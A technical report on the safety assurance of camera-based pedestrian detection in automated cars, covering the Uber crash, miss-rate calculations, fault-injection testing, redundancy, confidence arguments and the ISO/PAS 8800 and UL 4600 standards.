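| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
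|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
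| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency but suppressed braking for one second. It then sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit her at about 63 km/h.

The changing classifications were a weakness of the perception software itself. The NTSB report gives two explanations for them that do not quite agree. According to one passage, the system failed to classify her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. According to another, the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but would not assign them the goal of crossing.

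The loss of her tracking history is the clearest interaction effect. Whenever the classification changed, the prediction software disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Either this rule or the unstable classifier might do little harm without the other. Together, they repeatedly left the software without evidence that she was approaching the car's lane.

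The missing goal was an insufficiency of specification. The software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only from the observed movement of someone it continuously classified as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed between junctions but had not provided for this in the software. Its test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, their operators reported occasionally meeting such people, and operator training covered these encounters.

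Uber had introduced the braking delay because of false alarms, so one component's false positives changed how another responded to real people. Even after the delay, the software would not brake hard merely to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Uber had switched off the car's original Volvo emergency braking because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brake module could not prioritise between commands from two systems. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the Volvo system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three.

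The human operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. They criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its cars and rarely checking recordings of the remaining one. They also noted that people are poor at monitoring automation, particularly when it seldom fails. The software relied on the operator in an emergency, but because it usually worked well, it was easier for her to stop watching. The investigators added that drugs had possibly impaired the pedestrian's judgement.

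After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's class changes, allows for people crossing anywhere, and brakes even if this would only make a collision less severe. Uber also phased out the delay and moved its radar to another frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. A better classifier alone would not have fixed any of these weaknesses. The crash is less informative about camera-based detection, because the system relied heavily on lidar and radar, and the pedestrian became visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before the impact.

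### One network from sensors to driving

End-to-end driving replaces some or all of the separate components with a network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path. This removes the interface where many of the failures above occurred. The system does not have to discard a pedestrian with a score of 0.3 for falling below a threshold, so even weak evidence of a person can make the car slow down. It also does not need an object list in which a change of class deletes a person's history.

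However, without a list of detections, engineers cannot apply a requirement such as "find every pedestrian at least 35 pixels tall". They have to use something closer to the original intention, such as "do not endanger pedestrians", which is harder to test. Engineers can check a box against a labelled image, but braking, slowing down or moving over may all be acceptable responses to the same scene. If the car does not respond at all, it is also unclear whether the network failed to register the pedestrian, predicted that the person would wait or gave too much weight to making progress.

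Developers can recover some of this information by training the network to produce detections as well. *DriveMamba* (2026) describes an end-to-end system evaluated separately on detection, mapping, prediction and planning. The errors in predicted movement include only detected objects, so a missed pedestrian does not worsen them. Even when the network draws a correct box around a pedestrian, it may not have used that box to plan the path. Engineers could check this with a contrastive evaluation that changes only the pedestrian, much as Zhu and colleagues changed only the acceleration.

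A single network is still coupled to the rest of the system at its input and output. It depends on the height of the camera, and other software may adjust its path before the car follows it. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) added a new layer of such software after a learned planner and tested it on 220 routes. Collisions fell from 117 to 97 even though the car drove further, so the rate fell from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre.

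## What evidence addresses failures that arise from coupling?

A limit such as "at most one missed image in five" makes sense only if the tracker, planner and brakes can tolerate that many misses. Engineers can calculate such a limit from an acceptable crash rate for the whole car, then test whether the assembled car behaves as the calculation assumes.

### From a crash target to a miss rate

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, observe that published safety cases rarely connect the car to the detector. One template gives a sample claim about crashes per million miles and another about a detector that identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of images, but does not show how the second affects the first. To close this gap, they split the crash probability for each dangerous scenario into three factors:

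P(crash) = P(S) × P(M | S) × P(crash | S and M)

S is the scenario, such as approaching a stopped car, and M is a pattern of misses that could be dangerous in that scenario. Developers add up the results for all scenarios and include an allowance for any they have overlooked. For example, a US classification of crash scenarios covers 99.4 per cent of reported crashes involving light vehicles. Basing the allowance on the remaining 0.6 per cent assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers.

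The worked example uses a lidar detector and a stopped car, but the same reasoning applies to cameras and pedestrians. The automated car approaches at 40 km/h, receives ten lidar scans per second and needs up to 55 scans to stop comfortably. In the worst case, it can no longer avoid a collision if it stops braking for 0.48 seconds, or five scans. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so the detector must miss at least 14 scans to cause a crash. To be cautious, Salay and colleagues treat any 14 misses among the 55 scans as a crash, even if they are scattered.

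If each scan is missed independently with probability p, the probability of at least 14 misses is

Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k scans out of 55. Salay and colleagues measured p on the driving data set KITTI, separately for ordinary scenes and for crowded ones with more than ten objects within 40 metres. They then used the upper end of a 99 per cent confidence interval instead of the measured rate:

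| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test scans with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit of miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| Upper limit of share of all scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Multiplying the last two rows and adding the products gives about one crash in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes account for 89 per cent of this figure, although the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them than in the other scenes. This is because the sample had only 67 scans, which puts the upper limit on the miss rate far above the measured 4.5 per cent. If the same rate had come from 1,479 scans, the total would be almost nine times lower. Developers can therefore use the calculation to see which data to collect next.

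Salay and colleagues calculate a final risk of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per scan, using upper limits for the detector's miss rates. If a vehicle approaches a stopped car every 500 metres, as they assume, this amounts to one crash in about 5,000 kilometres. With the measured miss rates, it would be one in roughly 850,000 kilometres, so most of the estimated risk comes from uncertainty about the detector.

Both figures depend on misses being independent, and the earlier calculation for repeated misses showed how misleading that assumption can be. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is invalid for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every scan. If one in 10,000 stopped cars were unusual in this way, those cars would add as much risk as the whole calculated limit.

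A developer reverses the calculation to obtain a detector requirement. If the target for this scenario is one crash in 10 million kilometres, which is equivalent to one in 20 million approaches, the miss rate can be at most about 4.2 per cent per scan. The upper confidence limit on the measured miss rate must not exceed this value, so a detector with a measured rate of 3.5 per cent would need about 4,600 independent test scans to pass.

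### Working backwards from the brakes

Czarnecki and Kuwajima extend this approach to other components and kinds of error. Their STEAM model (SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model) adds time to ISO's cause-and-effect model. In STEAM, a hazardous error sequence is a series of errors that causes hazardous behaviour, and a hazardous error pattern describes a class of such sequences. Their MoSAFE method (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors) finds these patterns by working back from the car's behaviour towards the detector.

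In the main example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) should brake at 1 m/s² and stop 5 metres behind a stationary vehicle. In an emergency, it can brake at 8 m/s². The normal approach takes 15 seconds, or 150 images at ten per second.

The analysis first interrupts the braking in a simple model of the car's motion. During an interruption, the car accelerates at 1 m/s², as it might on an empty road. An interruption is most dangerous late in the approach, when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is 8.2 metres from the other vehicle. If the car then accelerates for 1.97 seconds, it reaches 4.5 m/s and travels 6.9 metres, which leaves 1.3 metres. Emergency braking from that speed also takes about 1.3 metres (4.5²/16), so the two vehicles just touch. Interruptions totalling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a collision. Interruptions totalling more than 3.57 seconds could lead to an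 impact at over 10.3 m/s (37 km/h), which belongs to the most severe of four injury classes.

The next step back is the planner, which stops braking whenever the tracker reports no vehicle. The dangerous patterns in the tracker's output therefore correspond to those in the braking.

The tracker is harder to analyse because it bridges short gaps in detection, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima use a cautious simplification. They treat every approach with 19 or more missed images as potentially dangerous, even if the tracker would have bridged many of the misses. A collision requires at least 19 misses because 1.97 seconds contains 19 complete steps of 0.1 seconds and the tracker never adds misses. In this model, 18 misses out of 150 cannot cause a collision in any order.

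The backward reasoning stops at the detector because nobody can describe every image that leads to a miss. Engineers use test recordings to estimate how often the detector fails in 19 or more images during an approach, with separate estimates for different weather, roads and types of vehicle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that this makes it unnecessary to find out what triggered each miss, although identifying triggering conditions is part of ISO 21448. Their argument is reasonable for estimating risk if the test conditions are representative, but engineers still need to know the cause of a weakness to correct it.

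The injury classes in this example apply to people wearing seat belts in the front of the moving car. An impact at up to 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) falls into the lowest class, but a pedestrian hit at that speed could be badly hurt. For pedestrians, developers should therefore use the limit for any contact.

MoSAFE also needs human-interpretable signals between components, such as a list of objects. Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge that the backward analysis does not work for driving systems that consist mainly of neural networks, whose internal signals have no defined meaning.

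### Counting the misses that matter

Average precision weights all missed pedestrians in a test equally. Salay and colleagues instead propose "risk-aware" metrics, which count only errors that could contribute to a particular hazard. In the stopped-car example, the metric measures only whether the detector misses the car directly ahead.

The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two detectors. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 pedestrians, 50 are in the car's path and close enough to require braking. Detector A misses 60 pedestrians, including two of these 50. Detector B misses 40, including ten of the 50. B has the lower overall miss rate, 4 per cent against 6, but it misses 20 per cent of the people for whom the car must brake, compared with 4 per cent for A.

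Developers can also weight each miss by how much it matters. Distance is easy to measure, but a nearby pedestrian walking away from the road may matter less than a distant one crossing it. Time to collision accounts for movement, although somebody waiting at the kerb has no predicted collision until they step out. A third option is to run the planner with and without the missed person and compare the two paths. This measures the effect on the car most directly, but the result can change with every new planner, and a person whom the planner wrongly ignores gets no weight.

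In simulated drives by Schreier and colleagues, average precision accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in collisions, and 92 per cent when nearby objects were given more weight. This evidence for weighting is encouraging but limited, since the gain may differ with another planner or for a camera that has to find pedestrians.

Standards leave developers considerable freedom in choosing this evidence. According to Hoss and colleagues, the draft of UL 4600 that they reviewed required false-negative and false-positive rates as evidence of perception performance and allowed "other relevant metrics" as a supplement. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy that clause without weighting misses by their consequences.

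### Testing the connections

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis based on STAMP, the method recommended earlier for finding inadequate control of a whole system. Analysts draw the car as a set of controllers that exchange commands and feedback. For each command, they ask whether danger could arise if it were missing, unnecessary, badly timed or applied for the wrong length of time. If they ask why the command to brake might come too late, they could find that the tracker waits for five consecutive detections while the detector may miss every fifth image.

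STPA can reveal such a conflict before anyone has built the car, but it does not show how often the conflict would matter. Other methods expose different couplings:

| Method | Coupling it can expose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | Conflicting rules and missing feedback | How often they cause harm |
| Fault injection (deliberately inserting errors) | Response of the tracker, planner and brakes to misses | Whether the detector produces such misses |
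| Closed-loop simulation | Cycles in which braking changes the next image | How a real camera would record the scene |
| Tests on the car's own computer | Delays, dropped images and lack of memory | Rare traffic situations |
| Regression tests after a change | The return of known failures | New couplings that the old tests do not cover |

Czarnecki and Kuwajima used fault injection in a closed-loop simulation to check a calibrated MoSAFE model's prediction that a car could tolerate 16 consecutive missed detections. They ran a complete driving system in a simulator with a detailed model of a real car's motion, and injected the misses by intercepting messages between the detector and the tracker. They injected sequences of more than 16 misses at the most dangerous moment and repeated each test 100 times. There were no collisions with 23 consecutive misses, but the car collided in 17 per cent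 of tests with 24 and in every test with 27.

The model was cautious mainly because it assumed the car would accelerate as hard as possible while the object was missing. Even so, a limit of 16 misses is better supported than one of 23, because a test with no collisions in 100 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of about 3 per cent. The car could also tolerate little extra delay, since the four misses between 23 and 27 last only 0.4 seconds at ten scans per second.

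All 500 runs took seven and a half hours on one desktop computer. Czarnecki and Kuwajima estimate that a search through random error sequences without the model would have needed orders of magnitude more runs. Such black-box testing uses the actual software, which may behave differently from an engineer's model, but it cannot prove that untested sequences are safe.

Engineers cannot judge an error by its average size alone. When Czarnecki and Kuwajima reduced the braking in their 15-second example by 14 per cent throughout, the car overshot its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres. A 50 per cent reduction made it overshoot by less than 2 metres, which was within the planned gap of 5 metres. The planner compensated for the weak braking by repeatedly recalculating how hard to brake. But a complete interruption of braking for only 13 per cent of the approach could cause a collision.

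Simulations on a powerful development computer can miss failures that occur on the car's own hardware. Fu and colleagues found that when the graphics processor was overloaded, their test system could drop an image and miss one or more objects. They avoided this in demanding tests by running the simulator on a separate machine and keeping the processor's load below 60 per cent. This was sensible for comparing driving software, but a safety test should also include the overload. They warn that a busy intersection could overload the computer in a real car, so the detector might lose images when there are the most people to detect.

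Regression tests, which developers repeat after a change, should cover every part of the argument that the change affects. With the template by Salay and colleagues, developers who retrain the detector can keep the same scenarios and test recordings. They only have to measure the detector's miss rates again, and can then recalculate the crash risk automatically.

A change elsewhere in the system can make the requirement inadequate without affecting the detector. If engineers set the tracker to drop an object after five missed scans instead of nine, ten misses would be enough for a crash in the stopped-car example. The calculated probability of that many misses in ordinary scenes is 0.33 per cent, almost 300 times the previous figure, but a regression test of the detector alone would show no difference.

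### How realistic are simulated sensor data?

Hoss and colleagues conclude that simulation can greatly reduce road testing for parts of the car defined mostly by software. They find that real-world tests remain essential for sensors, because sensors interact with their surroundings in complex ways that are hard to reproduce. A simulated camera might show the correct number of raindrops but not how they scatter an oncoming car's lights.

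The experiment with injected misses avoids most of this problem because the testers decided when the detector would miss the object. The simulator still had to reproduce the car's motion and the response of its software. Czarnecki and Kuwajima report that the car's braking in the simulator closely resembled its braking on a test track. This supports the predicted consequences of a miss, but it provides no evidence about how often a real detector misses objects.

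Testing some couplings requires simulated images, for example when braking tilts the camera. Testers can check how realistic these images are by recreating recorded scenes in the simulator and comparing the detector's errors person by person. This comparison is necessary because a simulation can reproduce the detector's miss rate without reproducing the causes of its errors. For example, suppose the detector misses ten of 100 people in the real images and ten of the same 100 in the simulated ones. If it misses only one person in both, the overlap is no greater than expected by chance.

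### Redundant sensors

A second sensor can detect a pedestrian whom the first one misses. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians independently, both miss the same pedestrian in 0.01 per cent of cases. But suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as a parked van that blocks both views. Both sensors then miss 0.1 per cent of pedestrians for that reason. Each sensor's other misses, 0.9 per cent of pedestrians, are independent and coincide by chance for about 0.008 per cent. The joint miss rate is therefore about 0.11 per cent, about 11 times the rate if all misses were independent.

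A third sensor with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared 0.1 per cent would remain. Moving one sensor to get a different view past the van might help more. Software can also cause shared failures. A common tracker can discard correct detections from both sensors, and two networks trained on the same faulty labels may miss the same people.

Developers have to test both sensors on the same pedestrians at the same time, because separate tests cannot reveal the shared misses. With 10,000 pedestrians, they would expect one shared miss if the sensors failed independently and about 11 in the example with a shared cause. The sample has to include difficult conditions, because two sensors that fail independently in clear weather may fail together in heavy rain.

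Redundancy can also increase false alarms. If each of two sensors falsely reports an obstacle in 1 per cent of cases and the car brakes when either sensor reports one, the car will brake unnecessarily in almost 2 per cent of cases. Requiring both sensors to agree would remove most of these false alarms, but the car would then not brake for any pedestrian whom either sensor misses.

### Parallel driving channels

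A car can also have several complete driving channels, each with its own perception and planning. Fu and colleagues tested whether such channels fail at different times by running three existing systems in the same simulated traffic: Baidu's Apollo 5.0 for city driving, Autoware.Auto for parking and comma.ai's openpilot for highways. The simulations included ten versions of random crossing traffic and one scene with a single vehicle ahead, all in good light and clear weather.

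The systems made 42 errors in total. Apollo missed two objects, Autoware.Auto four and openpilot 17. Even Apollo, the most capable system, had weaknesses that another could have covered. It detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's route, while Autoware.Auto tracked the same cyclist from the edge of the junction. Both systems used lidar to detect objects in this set-up, so different software can provide some diversity even with the same type of sensor.

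The test supports the idea that channels can complement each other, but it does not show that switching between them makes a car safer. A script drove the car, so the channels' decisions did not affect what happened next. Fu and colleagues also ran the systems one after another and did not report how many errors the systems shared, which a developer would need to know to estimate the joint failure rate.

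The proposed design, Daruma, compares the channels while the car is driving. It checks each planned path against every channel's model of the surroundings, which gives nine checks for three channels. In one example, two of the three channels detect a child crossing the street, but only one plans to stop. A majority vote on the plans would let the car continue. Daruma would detect a collision risk for both continuing paths in the models that contain the child, so the car could choose the path that stops.

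If all three channels miss the child, all nine checks may look safe. Fu and colleagues accept that some shared insufficiencies are inevitable and recommend choosing channels with different weaknesses. They also warn that a poor channel can make the system worse. For instance, if it often reports nonexistent pedestrians, safe paths from the other channels will appear dangerous.

The component that selects between channels adds another coupling. If a new channel takes over just before a crossing but has tracked the pedestrian for only two images, it may have less information about the person's movement than the channel it replaces. Testers should therefore inject errors around the moment of switching, when each channel may appear to work on its own. Fu and colleagues left simulation and road tests of Daruma to future work.

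### Too few tests, too ideal a simulation

Tests of the whole car are hard to rely on because dangerous failures are so rare that a test fleet may not encounter them. A simulator can produce them in large numbers, but it may leave out the details that cause them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one crash in 10 million kilometres, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million kilometres without a crash. A major software update could make much of that evidence obsolete.

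Each test is best used for the part of the argument it can support. Testers can use real recordings to measure how often the detector misses people for long periods, fault injection to check whether the rest of the car tolerates those misses, and tests on the car's own computer to check whether it delivers detections in time. Hoss and colleagues cite a US testing framework that also favours examining perception directly, because testers can then measure detection distance, class and position. If they observe only the car's path, they may not notice that it stopped for a pedestrian it detected almost too late.

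When the evidence is divided this way, the conclusion depends on the assumptions that connect the parts. In the stopped-car example, these include that misses are independent, that the tracker tolerates eight consecutive misses and that the list of dangerous scenarios is complete. A limited number of system tests can be useful if testers use them to check these assumptions rather than to estimate the crash rate directly. For example, testers can place an unusual vehicle or a wheelchair user in front of the car and check whether the detector misses them several times in a row.

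Czarnecki and Kuwajima recommend a similar sequence, in which detailed simulations test the assumptions of simpler models and track tests check the simulations' assumptions. They would use road tests mainly to discover new scenarios and to collect data for testing the detector and estimating how often each scenario occurs. A new scenario may need its own limit on misses, because a person who steps out from behind a van leaves the car much less time to react than a vehicle visible from 100 metres away.

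## How much confidence can the combined evidence justify?

Recordings, simulations and track tests each support one part of the assurance case for a pedestrian detector. Someone must still judge whether a score on a few thousand test images justifies a claim about millions of future encounters. Safety engineers justify that judgement in a confidence argument, which accompanies the assurance case and sets out why its evidence and reasoning deserve trust.

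### From a test score to a claim about the road

Burton and colleagues mark six "assurance claim points" in their assurance case where developers must give such reasons. The table shows how these points apply to an invented claim that the detector finds at least 97 per cent of pedestrians who are up to 35 per cent hidden.

| Point | What developers have to show | Question for partly hidden pedestrians |
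|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assumptions about the operating environment and connected components are valid | Do parked cars often hide more than 35 per cent of a person? |
| 2 | The performance required of the detector is enough for the safety of the whole car | Can the car tolerate the remaining 3 per cent? |
| 3 | The training process, type of network and settings suit the task | Can this network recognise a person from the head and shoulders? |
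| 4 | The training data are sufficient | Do they show people hidden from below, above and the side? |
| 5 | The test data are sufficient | Do they include enough of each kind to reveal a weakness? |
| 6 | The results on the test data support the claim | Does a high score go with a high detection rate on the road? |

Points 5 and 6 support a condition that connects the test with the road. In simplified notation, it is

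E(s) > T ⇒ P(G) > C

Here, s is a sample of inputs that satisfy the contract's assumptions, E(s) is the score on that sample, and T is the target score. P(G) is the probability that the detector meets its guarantee on inputs that satisfy the same assumptions, and C is the probability the contract requires.

A test can establish only how a detector scores on a sample of inputs. To draw conclusions from that score about how the detector will perform in use, developers have to argue that the sample can reveal dangerous faults and that it represents the whole range of inputs. They also have to argue that the score is related to performance in use, and that the result extends to the full range even if some causes of failure are unknown.

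Suppose the detector finds 2,940 of 3,000 partly hidden people in a test, or 98 per cent. If the trials are independent, the 95 per cent lower confidence limit is about 97.5 per cent, which is above the claimed 97 per cent. However, only 100 of these people have hidden legs, and the detector misses 31 of them, compared with 29 of the other 2,900. If half of the partly hidden pedestrians on the road have hidden legs, and the detection rate for each group stays the same, the detector will find only 84 per cent of all partly hidden pedestrians.

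The weakest part of the argument in this example is the representativeness of the sample, which falls under point 5. The developer included partly hidden people, as required, but nobody specified which part of the body should be hidden. The feature-map experiment on legs led Burton and colleagues to a similar doubt about ordinary test sets. Developers can correct this weakness by recording which body parts are hidden and weighting the results. They cannot do this for a kind of obstruction that nobody has thought of, so the extension to unknown causes remains weak even after such corrections.

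Burton and colleagues concluded in 2019 that existing evaluation methods provided evidence of "only limited value" for a safety case. They expected a combination of methods to do better, but saw no agreement in the industry on which combination would be enough.

### How many successful trials are enough?

Even a perfect test score has a statistical limit. Let a trial be one encounter with a pedestrian, and let the car fail if it loses the person for dangerously long. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p for which this probability is only 5 per cent:

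(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Testers therefore need about three million encounters without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. A single failure raises that number to about 4.7 million. More generally, Burton says that a lower target failure rate requires a more exact estimate.

Counting images instead of encounters makes the evidence look stronger than it is. At 50 images per encounter, three million images come from 60,000 encounters. If the detector tends to miss the same person in all 50 images, the limit on its miss rate is closer to one in 20,000.

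An incomplete operating context makes the sample unrepresentative. Suppose that one pedestrian in a hundred appears in fog and that all three million trials took place in clear air. The trials put an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate in clear air, but no limit on the rate in fog. The car might fail every time in fog, so the upper limit on the overall failure rate is about one in a hundred. An engineer who has overlooked the gap will report one in a million. If they knew about it, they could test in fog or exclude fog from the conditions in which the car may operate.

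Unstated assumptions can also make trials dependent. A test centre might stage three million encounters with 30 actors, all of whom walk upright. If a miss depends mainly on the person's appearance, the centre has only 30 independent trials. The result is compatible with the detector missing almost 10 per cent of people like the actors, and it sets no limit on the miss rate for wheelchair users.

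Because software changes can interact with the rest of the system, test results from one version may not apply to the next. A test fleet that meets 250,000 pedestrians a month reaches three million in a year. But if developers change the software every month, only 250,000 of those encounters test the current version, which is enough to show only that its failure rate is below about one in 83,000. The encounters may also not be independent, since braking for one pedestrian can change how the car approaches another.

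Developers would like to reuse evidence from older versions and other places, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a conservative Bayesian framework for doing so. Bayesian methods combine a prior belief with new data, so developers could need fewer new trials if they had good reason to believe that a change did no harm. But they need evidence for that belief too, because a change that seems minor can affect every distance estimate, as in the earlier example of a lowered camera.

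### Combining different kinds of evidence

Developers can reduce the number of trials by dividing the claim into parts. To show that the car dangerously loses at most one pedestrian in a million, they might establish that the detector loses at most one in 1,000 and that checks during driving catch all but one in 1,000 of these losses. By the 3/n rule, each part needs only about 3,000 successful trials. The two 95 per cent limits together give at least 90 per cent confidence in the combined claim.

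Developers have to test the checks on 3,000 losses. At one loss per 1,000 encounters, collecting them on the road would again take three million encounters. Developers can insert artificial losses instead, but they then have to show that these resemble real ones, because a radar check may catch every randomly deleted pedestrian and still fail when a parked van blocks both sensors.

Burton's version of the argument sets a target for each relevant property of the network and, where needed, for the share of errors caught by checks during driving. If measurements show that the detector meets all the targets, developers infer that its failure rate is acceptable. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and says developers should choose evidence that makes the leap as small as possible.

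Combining evidence from different methods justifies more confidence only if the methods have different blind spots. A mathematical proof of robustness can establish that no small change to a given image, such as sensor noise up to a stated strength, will alter the network's answer. A test set cannot, because it contains only some of the possible changes. But Burton and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the chosen images and small changes to them, and that its relation to performance on the road is unclear. If neither the proof nor the test set includes an image of a wheelchair user, both leave that case unchecked.

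### Doubts about context, evidence and inference

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, examine where such gaps enter an argument by separating doubts about its context (the background information taken as given), its evidence, and the inference from evidence to claim.

They apply the distinction to out-of-distribution detection, in which a monitor tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data:

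- **Context.** Developers assume that they can tell familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Without a full understanding of what a pedestrian can look like, they cannot draw that line precisely.
- **Evidence.** They test the monitor on unfamiliar images, but such inputs are rare on the road, and the test images may differ from those the car will meet.
- **Inference.** They conclude that the monitor makes the car safer. This follows only if unfamiliar inputs cause a substantial share of dangerous errors, which they may not know.

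An excellent result on the second point therefore cannot offset a wrong assumption about the first or third. Burton and Herd recommend dedicated tests with artificial images to support the evidence, and experiments on the causes of errors to support the inference.

They also adapt a four-level scale of uncertainty from Dow (2012). The first two levels concern randomness and statistical confidence, which developers can express in numbers. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete, and the fourth whether anyone understands how the system and its surroundings work. At the fourth level, developers have to rely largely on qualitative judgement.

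A small doubt at the upper levels can outweigh a very precise measurement. Suppose tests limit the failure rate to one in a million, provided that the test set is representative. The developer is 99 per cent sure that it is, and expects a failure rate of one in 1,000 if it is not. The average of the two rates, weighted by these probabilities, is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Doubling the number of test images would reduce this by less than 5 per cent, because nearly all the risk comes from the 1 per cent doubt. The developer would gain more by having another team examine the test set.

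Burton and Herd rate the uncertainty from an incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian as potentially severe. They suggest requiring the car to detect every obstacle, human or not, which would avoid disputes over whether a firefighter or a person on a scooter belongs to the class. However, the car must still identify which obstacles are people so that its prediction software can account for a sudden step into the road.

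They conclude that a convincing case may eventually be possible if the environment and task are highly uncertain but the system's behaviour is well understood, or if the network is opaque but its task is simple and well defined. If the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing case "not conceivable" with current methods. A camera-based neural network that must recognise every pedestrian in unrestricted city traffic seems to belong in this last group, unless the developer simplifies the task or restricts where and how the car drives.

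### What ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 require

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies this kind of reasoning to AI in production road vehicles. According to its official summary, the document covers risks from output insufficiencies as well as from systematic errors and random hardware errors. The summary also lists safety-related properties from which developers can build a convincing assurance claim among the document's contents, but not detailed guidance on particular methods such as deep neural networks.

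ISO's published contents list includes a chapter on assurance arguments, with sections on their context, categories of evidence, quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and how to evaluate the finished argument. Another chapter covers data collection after release, periodic re-evaluation of the argument, and retraining and renewed approval. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the document also recommends deriving safety requirements from insufficiencies discovered in operation.

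*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers have already converted the vehicle's acceptable risk into measurable requirements for the AI component. It argues that developers of level 3 systems have no such requirements to start from. Salay and colleagues tried to supply this missing connection between crash target and miss rate. ISO/PAS 8800 may change, since ISO listed it for revision on 10 February 2026.

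UL 4600, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), concentrates on the argument as a whole. It requires a safety case built on claims and includes long lists of topics for developers to consider. According to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*, these topics include independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which track whether claims in the safety case hold.

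Conformity with UL 4600 does not show that a car has reached a particular level of safety. UL states that the standard defines neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable risk levels. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Philip Koopman, who helped lead the standard's development, says, "We're not standardizing the product." The 2023 edition's scope statement, as published by the standards database GlobalSpec, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. It also states that the prompt lists are not exhaustive, so developers are still responsible for considering fog or wheelchair users even if no prompt mentions them.

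*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates a battery's state of charge. This is a much easier case than pedestrian detection because the network estimates a single physical quantity. The study leaves out ISO 21448 on the grounds that the system has no complex sensors.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) provides reusable argument structures for systems that connect vision and language directly to driving actions. These templates save work and make it harder to forget a claim, but each developer still has to supply the evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS, a widely used guide to assurance cases for machine learning, for concentrating on development and offering little support for automating how evidence is managed. Both limitations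 matter for cars whose software and surroundings keep changing.

### Evidence from cars on the road

Monitoring after release can reveal conditions that no developer listed. The National Academies consider it essential in "open worlds", where a system will encounter new kinds of object even within its operational design domain. They describe an outer loop in which developers detect something new, collect data on it, retrain the system and adapt its behaviour.

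Burton and Herd use a similar loop to update the assurance case. If observations confirm an assumption, developers may be able to relax a restriction after re-evaluating the argument. They may have to restrict the car or take it out of service if observations contradict the assumption. They also have to show that an update meant to fix one weakness doesn't cause an unacceptable loss elsewhere.

Monitoring reveals a problem sooner in a larger fleet. Suppose an unknown condition causes a dangerous miss once in 10 million kilometres, and each car drives 15,000 kilometres a year. A fleet of 1,000 cars would encounter the problem 1.5 times a year on average and would have a 22 per cent chance of not encountering it in the first year. A fleet of 100,000 cars would encounter it about 150 times a year. But the larger fleet also exposes many more people to the danger before developers can correct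 the problem.

Many of these events will be hard to find in the data. A detector's output contains no entry for a pedestrian it missed, so the developer needs another source, such as a radar, a driver's intervention or a later image in which the detector finds the same person. If the monitoring system catches only half of all failures, a year without a recorded failure gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 6/n instead of 3/n. To calculate that limit, the developer has to know what share of failures the system catches, which is difficult to establish when the rest were never recorded.

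*Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) notes that NHTSA requires companies to report crashes of vehicles equipped with automated systems. But crash reports leave out the near misses that could have given an earlier warning. In the Tesla investigation, NHTSA also suspected under-reporting. The agency took 17 months to move from the preliminary evaluation to the engineering analysis, while drivers continued to use the software.

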